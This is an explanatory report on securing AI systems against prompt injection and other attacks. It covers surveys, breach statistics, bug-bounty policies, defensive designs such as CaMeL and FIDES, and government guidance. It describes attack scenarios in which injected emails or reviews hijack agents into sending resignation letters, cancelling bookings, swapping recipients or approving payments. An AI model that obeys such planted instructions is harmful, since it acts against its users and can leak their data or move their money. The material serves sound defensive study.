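Incident records leave out attacks that the victims never noticed or preferred not to discuss. Surveys fill part of this gap, because researchers can promise anonymity and can ask about missing defences as well as attacks. However, the quality of the answers depends on the respondents' knowledge, which in this field has often been poor.

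### Early interviews and questionnaires

The best-known early survey is *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, for which Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. They reported that just under 90% of the organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, while the detailed results give 22 of 25 because three government bodies didn't answer the question properly.

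Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried more about phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular programming toolkits from large companies were already secure against such attacks.

The sample had no start-ups, and 22 of the 28 organisations were in fields such as finance, health and cybersecurity, where people tend to take security seriously. The average company may therefore have been even less prepared. But the interviews are old. Data poisoning was the attack that most organisations feared, and prompt injection wasn't on the list the interviewers read out.

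*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17.3%) said they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. When asked for a short description, only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. Nine gave no useful detail, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as intruders using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

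Even the five are doubtful. Two were errors by self-driving cars that the respondents didn't think anyone had caused on purpose. The clearest case involved workers labelling training data who stalled or sabotaged the work because they felt threatened by automation. Counting only the answers to the first question would have given nearly five times as many attacks as the descriptions support.

Grosse and colleagues also asked about an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

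Other researchers found little awareness of any of these threats. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier interview study by Boenisch and colleagues, which attributed this to companies putting functionality before security. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a follow-up that Grosse also led, explains it more charitably, reporting that companies gave outsiders so little access to their models that many attacks from the research literature couldn't be carried out. That was a reasonable defence of practitioners at the time, but it doesn't apply to an agent that reads email from strangers.

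### IBM's breach reports

The most widely quoted recent figures come from an annual study in which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have recently had a data breach. IBM pays for the study, analyses the results and sells the kinds of security products that the results favour. The table combines figures from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) with figures from the next edition, as reported in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) and Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of that edition.

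| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, all with a recent breach | 600 | 602 |
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Had a breach of their own AI models or applications | 13% (about 78) | 21% (about 126) |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Had an incident involving AI tools that staff used without approval | 20% | 43% |
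| Had a finished policy for governing AI | 37% | 32% |

The 97% figure describes about 76 organisations, all of which had already had a breach involving AI, though people often quote it as if it described companies in general. In the 2026 report, the controls in question include giving each employee only the access their role requires and asking for a second proof of identity at login. These controls have existed for decades, so the figure is mainly evidence that organisations neglect available defences, not that the defences they need have yet to be invented.

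The reported causes support this reading. According to IBM's press release (2026), the most common were compromised plug-ins, applications and connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). In the 2025 report, prompt injection played a part in 17% of the AI incidents (about 13 organisations) and data poisoning in 15% (about 12). The 2026 report puts the average cost of a breach involving prompt injection at $5.89 million, but if prompt injection played a part in the same share of AI incidents as the year before, that average comes from only about 21 organisations.

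IBM also reports that 40% of all 602 organisations in the 2026 study had access controls on their AI models and data. If both questions referred to the same controls, about 10 of the 241 organisations with controls had an AI breach (4%), compared with about 116 of the 361 without them (32%). The controls probably do help, but people whose AI system has just been breached are likely to decide that its controls weren't "proper", even if they thought otherwise before the breach. Organisations that set up access controls may also be more careful in other ways.

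Wording makes a big difference too. The 2025 report states that 63% of organisations lacked AI governance policies, and a few pages later that 87% had "no governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk". The 2026 press release contrasts the 85% of organisations that planned to spend more on security after learning about advanced AI models with the 64% that planned to do so after a breach. Emerging Europe points out that the 85% is a share of only the 356 organisations that said in a follow-up survey they had heard of these models.

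### What self-reports can establish

Few companies would falsely claim to have no access controls, so IBM's figures are fairly good evidence that many organisations with AI breaches had neglected basic security. They are much weaker evidence of how common attacks are, because Ponemon studies only organisations that have had a breach, does not select them at random and has not tested whether those that refused to take part were different. IBM says that margins of error don't apply, and it believes that the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security.

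The sample also changes every year. The rise from 13% to 21% could reflect more attacks on AI, wider use of AI, or better recognition of AI incidents. The fall from 97% to 92% is too small to mean much.

Surveys may understate the number of attacks because respondents don't notice some and may keep quiet about others. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in an older article on the center's website that people are "very reluctant to talk about when they've been attacked". Surveys could also overstate the number if respondents mislabel ordinary incidents as attacks, which some of Grosse's respondents did.

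### A repair routine built for software bugs

Security teams have a well-practised routine for flaws in ordinary software. The finder tells the maker privately, and the flaw gets a severity score and a number in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The maker then publishes a patch, and customers check their version number to see whether they need it. The routine assumes that a programmer made a mistake in a particular place and can correct it without breaking much else.

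Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, explain why flaws in machine learning fit this routine badly. A model learns its behaviour from data, so there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct, and even partial repairs can reduce accuracy or require expensive retraining. In one competition to make an image classifier resist adversarial examples, the winning entry trained on more than a billion extra images and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Altered images still fooled it more than half the time. When OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3, it decided the problem didn't justify retraining at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

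Many models also adapt to their users. If a phone's face recognition learns its owner's face, an image that fools one phone may not fool another, so the maker can't easily tell which customers are at risk or whether a fix works for all of them.

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* on a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford held in July 2022. They write that experts often can't agree on what counts as a flaw. Someone whose sunglasses confuse a face recognition system might be attacking it, or might just be outdoors on a sunny day. They also expected companies that couldn't fully repair a model to be more likely to leave it online with known weaknesses.

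Both publications draw on discussions from before ChatGPT came out, and parts of them are out of date. Lohn and Hoffman described attacks on machine learning as brittle and often unsuccessful outside the laboratory, whereas contestants have since found attacks on language models that work across many products. But the most popular models now run on their developers' servers, so one new version can reach every user at once. The publications' main point still holds, because each new version reduces the problem without removing it.

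The CVE catalogue can record specific flaws in AI products. EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, received a number, a severity score and a fix like any other bug. The catalogue is less suited to the underlying weakness, which is that models tend to follow instructions in the content they read. No single vendor is responsible for that weakness, and no software version removes it. A security team that sees EchoLeak marked as fixed can treat that attack as resolved, but similar attacks may still work.

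### Who accepts reports of AI flaws

Many companies publish a policy on how to report security flaws, and some pay for good reports through a bug bounty. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found no public way to report a flaw at 36% of the companies, and only 18% had policies that mentioned AI. The table shows how many policies explicitly accept or exclude each type of flaw.

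| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data through an AI system | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

Few companies' bug bounty policies mention prompt injection, but most of those that do accept reports of it, so the common complaint that bug bounties exclude it is only partly right. Companies that don't mention it may still fix it. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI flaws. Researchers therefore don't know beforehand whether a company will welcome a report, ignore it or object to the testing.

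Piao and colleagues found that eight of the companies that exclude AI flaws objected that the flaws had no demonstrated effect on security, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model. Only two said that a patch wasn't possible, including OpenAI, which wrote that such flaws "cannot be fixed directly". Google also said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Paying only for problems the company can do something about is reasonable, but it gives outsiders less reason to look for the problems that nobody has solved. Anthropic, by contrast, extended its bounty to jailbreaks that get past its safeguards.

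Google's current bug bounty rules seem to base rewards on the harm an attack causes, not its method. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that a prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door qualifies. An attack that changes a victim's account or leaks private data also qualifies, but getting a chatbot to write something rude doesn't. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* made much the same distinction, accepting prompt injections that affected other users and excluding jailbreaks in the researcher's own session.

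OpenAI moved in the same direction in March 2026, when it announced that it would accept reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, provided they work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks stayed out of scope, except in occasional private programmes. The threshold saves staff from chasing attacks they can't reproduce, but it excludes some serious ones. An attack that works 10% of the time will hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 people's agents read it.

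Researchers may also not know which company to tell. Suppose a travel firm builds a booking assistant on another company's model, and hidden instructions in a hotel review make the assistant cancel customers' reservations. The model's developer could train the model to ignore such instructions, and the travel firm could require the customer's approval for cancellations. Neither company can make the other's fix, and each could reasonably regard the flaw as the other's responsibility.

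The surveys suggest that vendors and users sometimes leave security to each other. One organisation told Kumar and colleagues that it bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust. Lohn and Hoffman instead expected users to take on more of the work because vendors couldn't secure their models. About 48% of model developers have disclosure policies that cover AI, compared with 17% of other AI companies, so researchers are less likely to have a way to report a flaw in an application than one in a model. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either pass reports on to the model's developer or tell researchers whose model they use.

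### Do attackers have the advantage?

The argument that attackers have the advantage has four steps. After a developer releases a defence, attackers study it and adapt. They need to succeed only once. They can reuse a successful attack elsewhere. When the developer repairs the flaw, nobody can confirm that the repair is complete. Developers reply that they can see inside their own models, have far more computing power than most attackers and can ban anyone who misuses an account. This reply is quite strong against some of the steps but weak against others.

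A developer that runs its own model can keep improving the model's defences after release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects the agent in its web browser. An attacking model tries out injections in a simulator and receives the agent's full reasoning each time. Outsiders can't see this reasoning, and few have the same computing power. In one case the attacking model found an email that made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and gave it to every Atlas user.

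The reply fails for open-weight models, because developers can't recall copies already downloaded and attackers can inspect the weights. It is also weaker for a business that keeps an old version of a model because it has tested its own software with that version. Even when the model runs on the developer's servers, an attacker can reword an email in a minute, while the developer needs much longer to train and test a new version of the agent.

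Banning accounts makes a single success harder to get. If each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of working and the developer closes an account after 20 failures, each account gives the attacker about a 4% chance of success. The attacker therefore needs about 25 accounts on average. That would deter most casual users who want to jailbreak a chatbot, but not a group like those that Anthropic accused of copying its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

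Bans do even less against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company. The AI reads the malicious email through the victim's account. The attacker may still want an account for practice, and a developer that watches for this has a chance to stop the attack early. But the attacker can avoid being noticed by practising on an open-weight model and hoping that the attack works on other models, as attacks in public contests often did.

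Reusing an attack helps attackers most while it goes undetected. Once the developer notices one copy of a malicious email, it can protect every customer. OpenAI says it also uses attacks it observes in the wild in training. A reusable attack may therefore be valuable only until someone reports it, so attackers gain time when victims don't notice the attack or have no channel for reporting it. One developer's fix also doesn't protect customers of another developer whose model has the same weakness.

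The hardest of these problems to solve is verifying a repair. A programmer fixing SQL injection can check that every database query in the program uses the safe form. A developer that has retrained a model can show that the old attack no longer works and, with enough computing power, can try thousands of variations. But even if all of them fail, a different kind of attack may still work. OpenAI accepts that firm guarantees are difficult and writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expects to keep making attacks more expensive.

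Customers are in a worse position than developers, since they can't see the model's reasoning and usually can't tell what has changed between versions. Lohn and Hoffman concluded that security teams would have to try working attacks on their own systems, because scanning for version numbers wouldn't show whether the systems were safe. According to Emerging Europe, 25% of organisations in IBM's 2026 study reported doing such adversarial testing, up from 22% the year before. It was the only one of six comparable AI governance measures to become more common.

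## Tests of system designs that limit what a hijacked model can do

Nobody can verify that a retrained model will resist the next attack, so some engineers assume that it won't and rely on system-level defences to decide which of its actions to allow. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The output filter that caught exact copies of secrets in the April 2026 study is a very simple defence of this kind.

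Security engineers have used such gatekeepers since the 1970s, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A traditional gatekeeper checks whether a program has permission to take an action. That isn't enough for an email assistant, because the user has already given it permission to read and send email. Several newer designs also check whose text led to the action.

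### One email request through CaMeL

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published one of the best-known designs, CaMeL, in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. An ordinary agent would read the email and then decide what to do next, so text in the email could change its decision. CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

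1. The planning model receives the user's request but no outside text. It turns the request into a short program.
2. The interpreter runs the first line, which fetches the email, and records that the contents came from outside.
3. The reading model looks for Bob's address in the email. This model has no tools, and it can return only an email address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
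4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

The program might look like this:

```
email   = fetch_latest_email()
address = reading_model("What is Bob's address?", email)
send_email(to=address, text="We have a meeting tomorrow")
```

Suppose the email comes from a fraudster and makes the reading model return the fraudster's address instead of Bob's. The planning model never read the email, so the program still has the same three lines, and the assistant can't start deleting or forwarding emails. The false address reaches the third line, but the interpreter has a record of where it came from and stops to ask the user. The interpreter would also stop and ask if the fraudster had lied about Bob's address without planting any instructions.

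In 2023, Willison proposed this division between two models under the name "dual LLM". "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, showed that the division wasn't enough on its own, because the fraudster could still swap the address. CaMeL therefore added the interpreter's records and the policy.

### What CaMeL guarantees

If the interpreter works correctly, nothing in an email can add an action to the plan. An email can still affect which planned actions the assistant takes, for example if the plan is to reply only when the email contains a question. The policy separately limits where information can go.

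The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of what the reading model writes. If the user asks for a summary of the day's emails, a malicious email could make the reading model leave out a colleague's warning. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's creators say they don't aim to prevent this kind of harm.

The policy can also be wrong. A company might let the assistant email anyone who works there without asking the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could then use the assistant to ask a coworker to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert. If the policy leaves a decision to the user, they may not think about it. Willison worries that people who see constant requests for approval will agree to everything, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. A user who doesn't remember Bob's address could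 easily approve a plausible false one.

CaMeL also has smaller gaps. It treats the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes in a stranger's text, that text goes straight to the planning model. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels, which let an attacker learn private information from how the program runs, even if the program never sends that information.

### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

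CaMeL's creators reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark and used nearly three times as many tokens as an agent with no defence, which completed 84%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, later reported that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), though none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against it.

The *SecureClaw* researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code, which may explain part of the difference. CaMeL also depends heavily on good documentation, because its planning model has to write code that handles a tool's results without seeing them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add exact descriptions of those results before CaMeL worked reasonably well. They then tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points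 on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which seem to write better plans.

A better plan doesn't help when the agent can't know in advance what it will have to do. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan, for example because a shopping site requires a login before payment. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models. Without a defence, three of the models completed between 52% and 60%. DRIFT, which can adjust its plan and was designed by some of the same researchers, completed 30% to 37% with those three models and let through a few attacks.

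*AgentDyn* is close to the worst case for CaMeL, since every task in it requires replanning. The researchers count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. The share in real work is probably somewhere in between. CaMeL suits a request to pay a particular bill much better than a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

### FIDES

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, also tracks where data came from, but lets the agent plan as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for who could have written it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Carol may then read a summary of both. If the same groups could have written the documents, any of the four could have influenced the summary.

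Ordinary code checks the labels against two main policies. The agent can take an important action only if trusted text led to it, and it can send information only to people who may read that information.

If the planning model read a single outside email, everything the agent did afterwards would be untrusted, so FIDES gives the planning model a placeholder instead of the text. The planning model can use a separate reading model, which has no tools, to process the hidden text. In Bob's case, the policy could allow outside text in the body of the reminder but not in the recipient field, which would block the false address.

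FIDES can also pass a tiny amount of outside information to the planning model. If a user asks the assistant to add any meeting requested in an email to the calendar, the reading model passes on only a yes or no for whether there is a request. That output is too short to contain a planted instruction, although a deceptive email can still cause a false yes. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

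They ran those tests with GPT-4o and counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with the policies on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
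| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messages on Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The averages, weighted by the number of tasks of each type, are about 82%, 41% and 52%. Some failures were by design. In many banking tasks, the user asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, but FIDES didn't let an outside file authorise a payment. Others happened because GPT-4o sometimes confused the placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

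FIDES has much the same gaps as CaMeL. An email can make the reading model write an empty summary, and someone who can observe the agent's actions may be able to infer private information from them. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### Simpler rules for the same assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns. The strictest is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. Plan-then-execute fixes the list of actions before the agent reads anything. Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model, which returns something harmless such as yes or no. Context minimisation deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply, so a malicious message can't influence the reply. The remaining patterns are the dual LLM and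 code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses.

They expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness by planning first, because an email's contents should very rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. The *AgentDyn* results suggest that this expectation is too optimistic for open-ended requests.

Other rules don't require any particular software. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out in one agent. An email assistant normally has all three, so it has to give one up. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is similar, but its third item also includes any change the agent can make, such as deleting an email. It allows all three together if a person supervises the agent. Meta's options for an email assistant are to read only email from trusted senders, work without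 private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

David C's rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Narisetty and colleagues trace the same idea to the Biba model, a 1977 set of rules for protecting data. The middle column of the FIDES table gives a rough idea of how much the rule reduces an agent's usefulness, because that agent lost the right to take many important actions once it had read untrusted text. It completed half as many tasks as it did without the policies. Travel was an exception because many of the travel tools were allowed to work with untrusted text.

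Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. A sandbox protects the user's other files and programs, but it can't protect the mailbox, because the assistant needs access to it.

The table applies each design to the request to remind Bob.

| Design | What the assistant does | What an attacker's email could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Sends the reminder if the user trusts the address, and otherwise asks | A careless user approves a false address |
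| FIDES | Sends the reminder only if the address comes from trusted data | False text in the message, if the policy allows outside text there |
| Plan-then-execute | Reads the email and sends the reminder | The reminder goes to the wrong person |
| Action selector | Sends the reminder only if the developer put it on the menu | Nothing, because the model doesn't read the email |
| Lethal trifecta, giving up sending | Drafts the reminder for the user to send | A misleading draft |
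| Rule of Two, with approval | Sends the reminder after the user has checked it | A careless user approves a false address |
| Reduced privileges | Drafts the reminder, because the email's author has no right to send from the user's account | A misleading draft |
| Sandbox alone | Sends the reminder | Anything that the assistant can do in the mailbox |

The rules that bar the assistant from sending data are easy to understand and enforce, but they leave part of the job to the user. CaMeL and FIDES let the assistant do more by itself, but someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

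### Attackers who know the design

Most of the figures so far come from static tests, which made earlier defences look much stronger than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of another design, Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. They attacked the language model that writes this list and can extend it during a task.

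Progent reduced the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% of test cases to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases with Progent in place. While under attack, the agent completed about 26% of its tasks with Progent, down from 45% without it, and each task took roughly 15 times as many calls to a language model.

This result is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the changes meant to fool Progent also made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. The agent ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters, and the test used only eight user tasks from each of three groups. In one group, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The researchers, whose company builds this type of protection, describe the result as preliminary. They didn't test CaMeL or FIDES.

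Peters-Gill and colleagues found a way past CaMeL in teams of agents, where the team as a whole can break CaMeL's rules even though every agent follows them. A coordinating agent assigns jobs, and each of the other agents treats the coordinator's message as a request from its user. If that message includes text from an outside source, the receiving agent's planning model treats the text as a trusted instruction.

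The researchers tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL and in 0.2% with it. The researchers then changed the software so that agents send each other instructions and outside data separately, much as a parameterised query separates a command from its data. No attack then succeeded in 949 cases for each of five models. However, these attacks were static, and one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them even without a defence. The new version also still has a known fault in CaMeL's interpreter, which sometimes fails to record that one value depends indirectly on another.

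*Flowsh* (2026) presents an environment in which agents run commands, and which tracks how information moves between files and programs. In one test, the attacker controlled everything the model produced after an injection. No attack succeeded, even though Flowsh never asked the user for approval in this test, and it completed more tasks than any other defence that stopped every attack. This is a better way to test such designs, because the result depends only on the code and the policy, not on how persuasive the attack is.

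### What companies have deployed

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found 15 production systems, including Claude Code and ChatGPT, that pause to ask the user for approval. Together with settings that limit what an agent can reach, these approval requests were the most widely deployed type of protection in industry. Most of the systems ask about individual commands, and many let the user approve a command for the rest of the session or permanently, so the agent's permissions tend to grow with use.

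An approval step is easy to add to an existing product. CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent, and FIDES requires them to adopt a new planner. Progent is easier to try because it can work with an existing agent. But the results for all three come from benchmarks, which can't show whether customers would accept an agent that completes fewer tasks or would maintain the policies.

### CaMeL and the four tests

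Narisetty and colleagues point out that a change in structure ended SQL injection, not better detection, and they think the agent security field has now learned the same lesson. On this view, CaMeL could already be the equivalent of the parameterised query, and companies would only have to adopt it. However, the CaMeL paper says that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved".

CaMeL comes closest to passing the whole-class test if the class is defined as attacks in which outside text adds actions to an agent's plan. Its design stops these attacks, including ones nobody has tried yet, which no training method or detector can guarantee. But CaMeL doesn't stop an email from making the reading model write a false summary, which is also prompt injection. Parameterised queries give databases more complete protection, because no part of the database runs the attacker's input as commands.

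Attackers gain less from studying CaMeL than from studying a detector, because rewording an email doesn't change the interpreter's records. The faults in the interpreter and in the messages between agents are ordinary software problems that programmers can fix and check. Careless approvals and badly written policies are harder to fix. There have been few independent adaptive tests.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits. Official bodies give similar advice, but as a way to reduce the damage, not as a cure.

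CaMeL most clearly fails the usefulness test, at least for general assistants. A parameterised query barely limits what a website can do, while agents using CaMeL completed 7 percentage points fewer tasks in its creators' test and none in *AgentDyn*. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for particular jobs. An action selector is enough for a shop's chatbot that only has to link customers to their last order or the password-change page, and planted text can't make that chatbot do anything outside its fixed list of actions.

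## Guidance, laws and company documents on managing the remaining risk

A company whose email assistant might follow a stranger's instructions has four choices. It can avoid the risk by not using the assistant for email, reduce the risk with better safeguards, transfer the cost to someone else, such as an insurer, or accept the risk. Risk managers have long applied these four choices to fires and floods, and most organisations combine them.

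In Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of NIST explained that AI attacks call for this approach because "the number and power of attacks are greater than the available mitigation techniques". Models have since become much harder to hijack, but official bodies still advise organisations to plan for attacks that succeed.

### Avoiding the risk

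David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to judge the possible impact of a prompt injection by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. If an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has added safeguards, a language model may be a poor choice for the system.

For example, a housing charity might accept the risk of an attacker making its assistant write a rude reply, but not the risk of an attacker making it reveal the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. The charity could still use the assistant to answer general questions, as long as it had no access to the addresses. An organization can often avoid a risk by removing one tool or one kind of data and go ahead with the rest of the project.

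In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States gave stricter advice on agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the organisation may be able to simplify the task or stop doing it.

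Taken literally, this rule would exclude many of the agents that companies already use. An assistant that reads a finance director's email, for example, is doing a sensitive task. The agencies also give detailed advice on high-stakes actions, such as requiring both a person's approval and agreement among several agents, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than the rule allows.

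In December 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies block AI browsers until they could manage the risks adequately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type in whatever accounts the user has open. Gartner cited indirect prompt injection, but also warned that agents could make expensive mistakes when buying things or lose passwords to fake websites, and that employees could have the browser complete their cybersecurity training for them.

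The part about prompt injection is somewhat dated. In Anthropic's browsing tests, attacks worked far less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, and none worked against Opus 5 with safeguards on. But an agent that ignores injected instructions can still make mistakes, such as ordering the wrong printer.

A ban also works only if employees follow it, and many organisations in IBM's 2026 study had an incident involving AI tools that staff used without approval. If a company blocks AI browsers and offers no alternative, some employees may use them on their own computers, where the company can't control them.

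### Reducing the risk

David C groups the ways to reduce the risk under awareness, design, making attacks harder, and monitoring. Awareness comes first because many experienced web developers don't know much about prompt injection, and not every course on building AI systems covers it. Risk owners also need to know they can't buy a product that removes the risk. David C tells buyers to beware of vendors who claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer those who can explain how they reduce it.

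For design, he recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, for example by reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the proposal's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data, but David C is wary of filters that block known phrases.

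He suggests logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. If an assistant that normally has two failed calls a day has 60, someone should find out why. This is good advice against an attacker who practises on the victim's own system, but it helps less when the attacker can buy the same product and practise on that, because the victim may then receive only the finished attack.

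David C's steps follow a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation. According to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*, the specification has 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones that organisations can track, covering a system's life from design to retirement. In January, ETSI (2026) announced a full European standard that builds on the specification and lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks.

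ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets minimum requirements. Even if a supplier assesses the threat of prompt injection, records who is responsible for it and monitors the system, an attacker may still get through. The standard is probably most useful to buyers, who can ask a supplier for evidence on each requirement instead of relying on a general assurance that the product is secure.

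### New guidance on agents

NIST is revising its advice as AI agents become more common. In June 2026, it presented Vassilev's proof about guardrails as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof has a gap, but the recommendation doesn't depend on the proof. A model that resists this year's attackers may not resist next year's, which is reason enough to keep testing and updating it.

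On 9 November, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor to their taxonomy of attacks. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. The draft is open for public comment until 18 December, so the March 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

NIST has also begun a series on how agents should prove their identity and permissions, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Many agents use the identity of the employee they work for. If an agent has its own identity, the company can give it fewer permissions than the employee has, see in the logs which of them took an action, and shut off the agent without locking out the employee.

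NIST received more than 80 responses when it asked for views on securing agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position was that NIST should add material on agents to its existing security frameworks rather than build a new one. Amazon and Microsoft took this view, and both have a commercial interest in avoiding new rules. But Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which doesn't sell agents, also took this view.

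The six cyber agencies agree that AI security belongs within ordinary cybersecurity, and they illustrate this with invented incidents. In one, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. By taking over a minor tool connected to the agent, an attacker gains the agent's permissions, then changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do.

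Most of the agencies' remedies for this would have been familiar before language models existed:

- Give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires.
- Check those permissions every time the agent acts, and not just when it starts up.
- Use credentials that expire when the job is finished.
- Keep agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs.
- Make it possible to undo what an agent has done.

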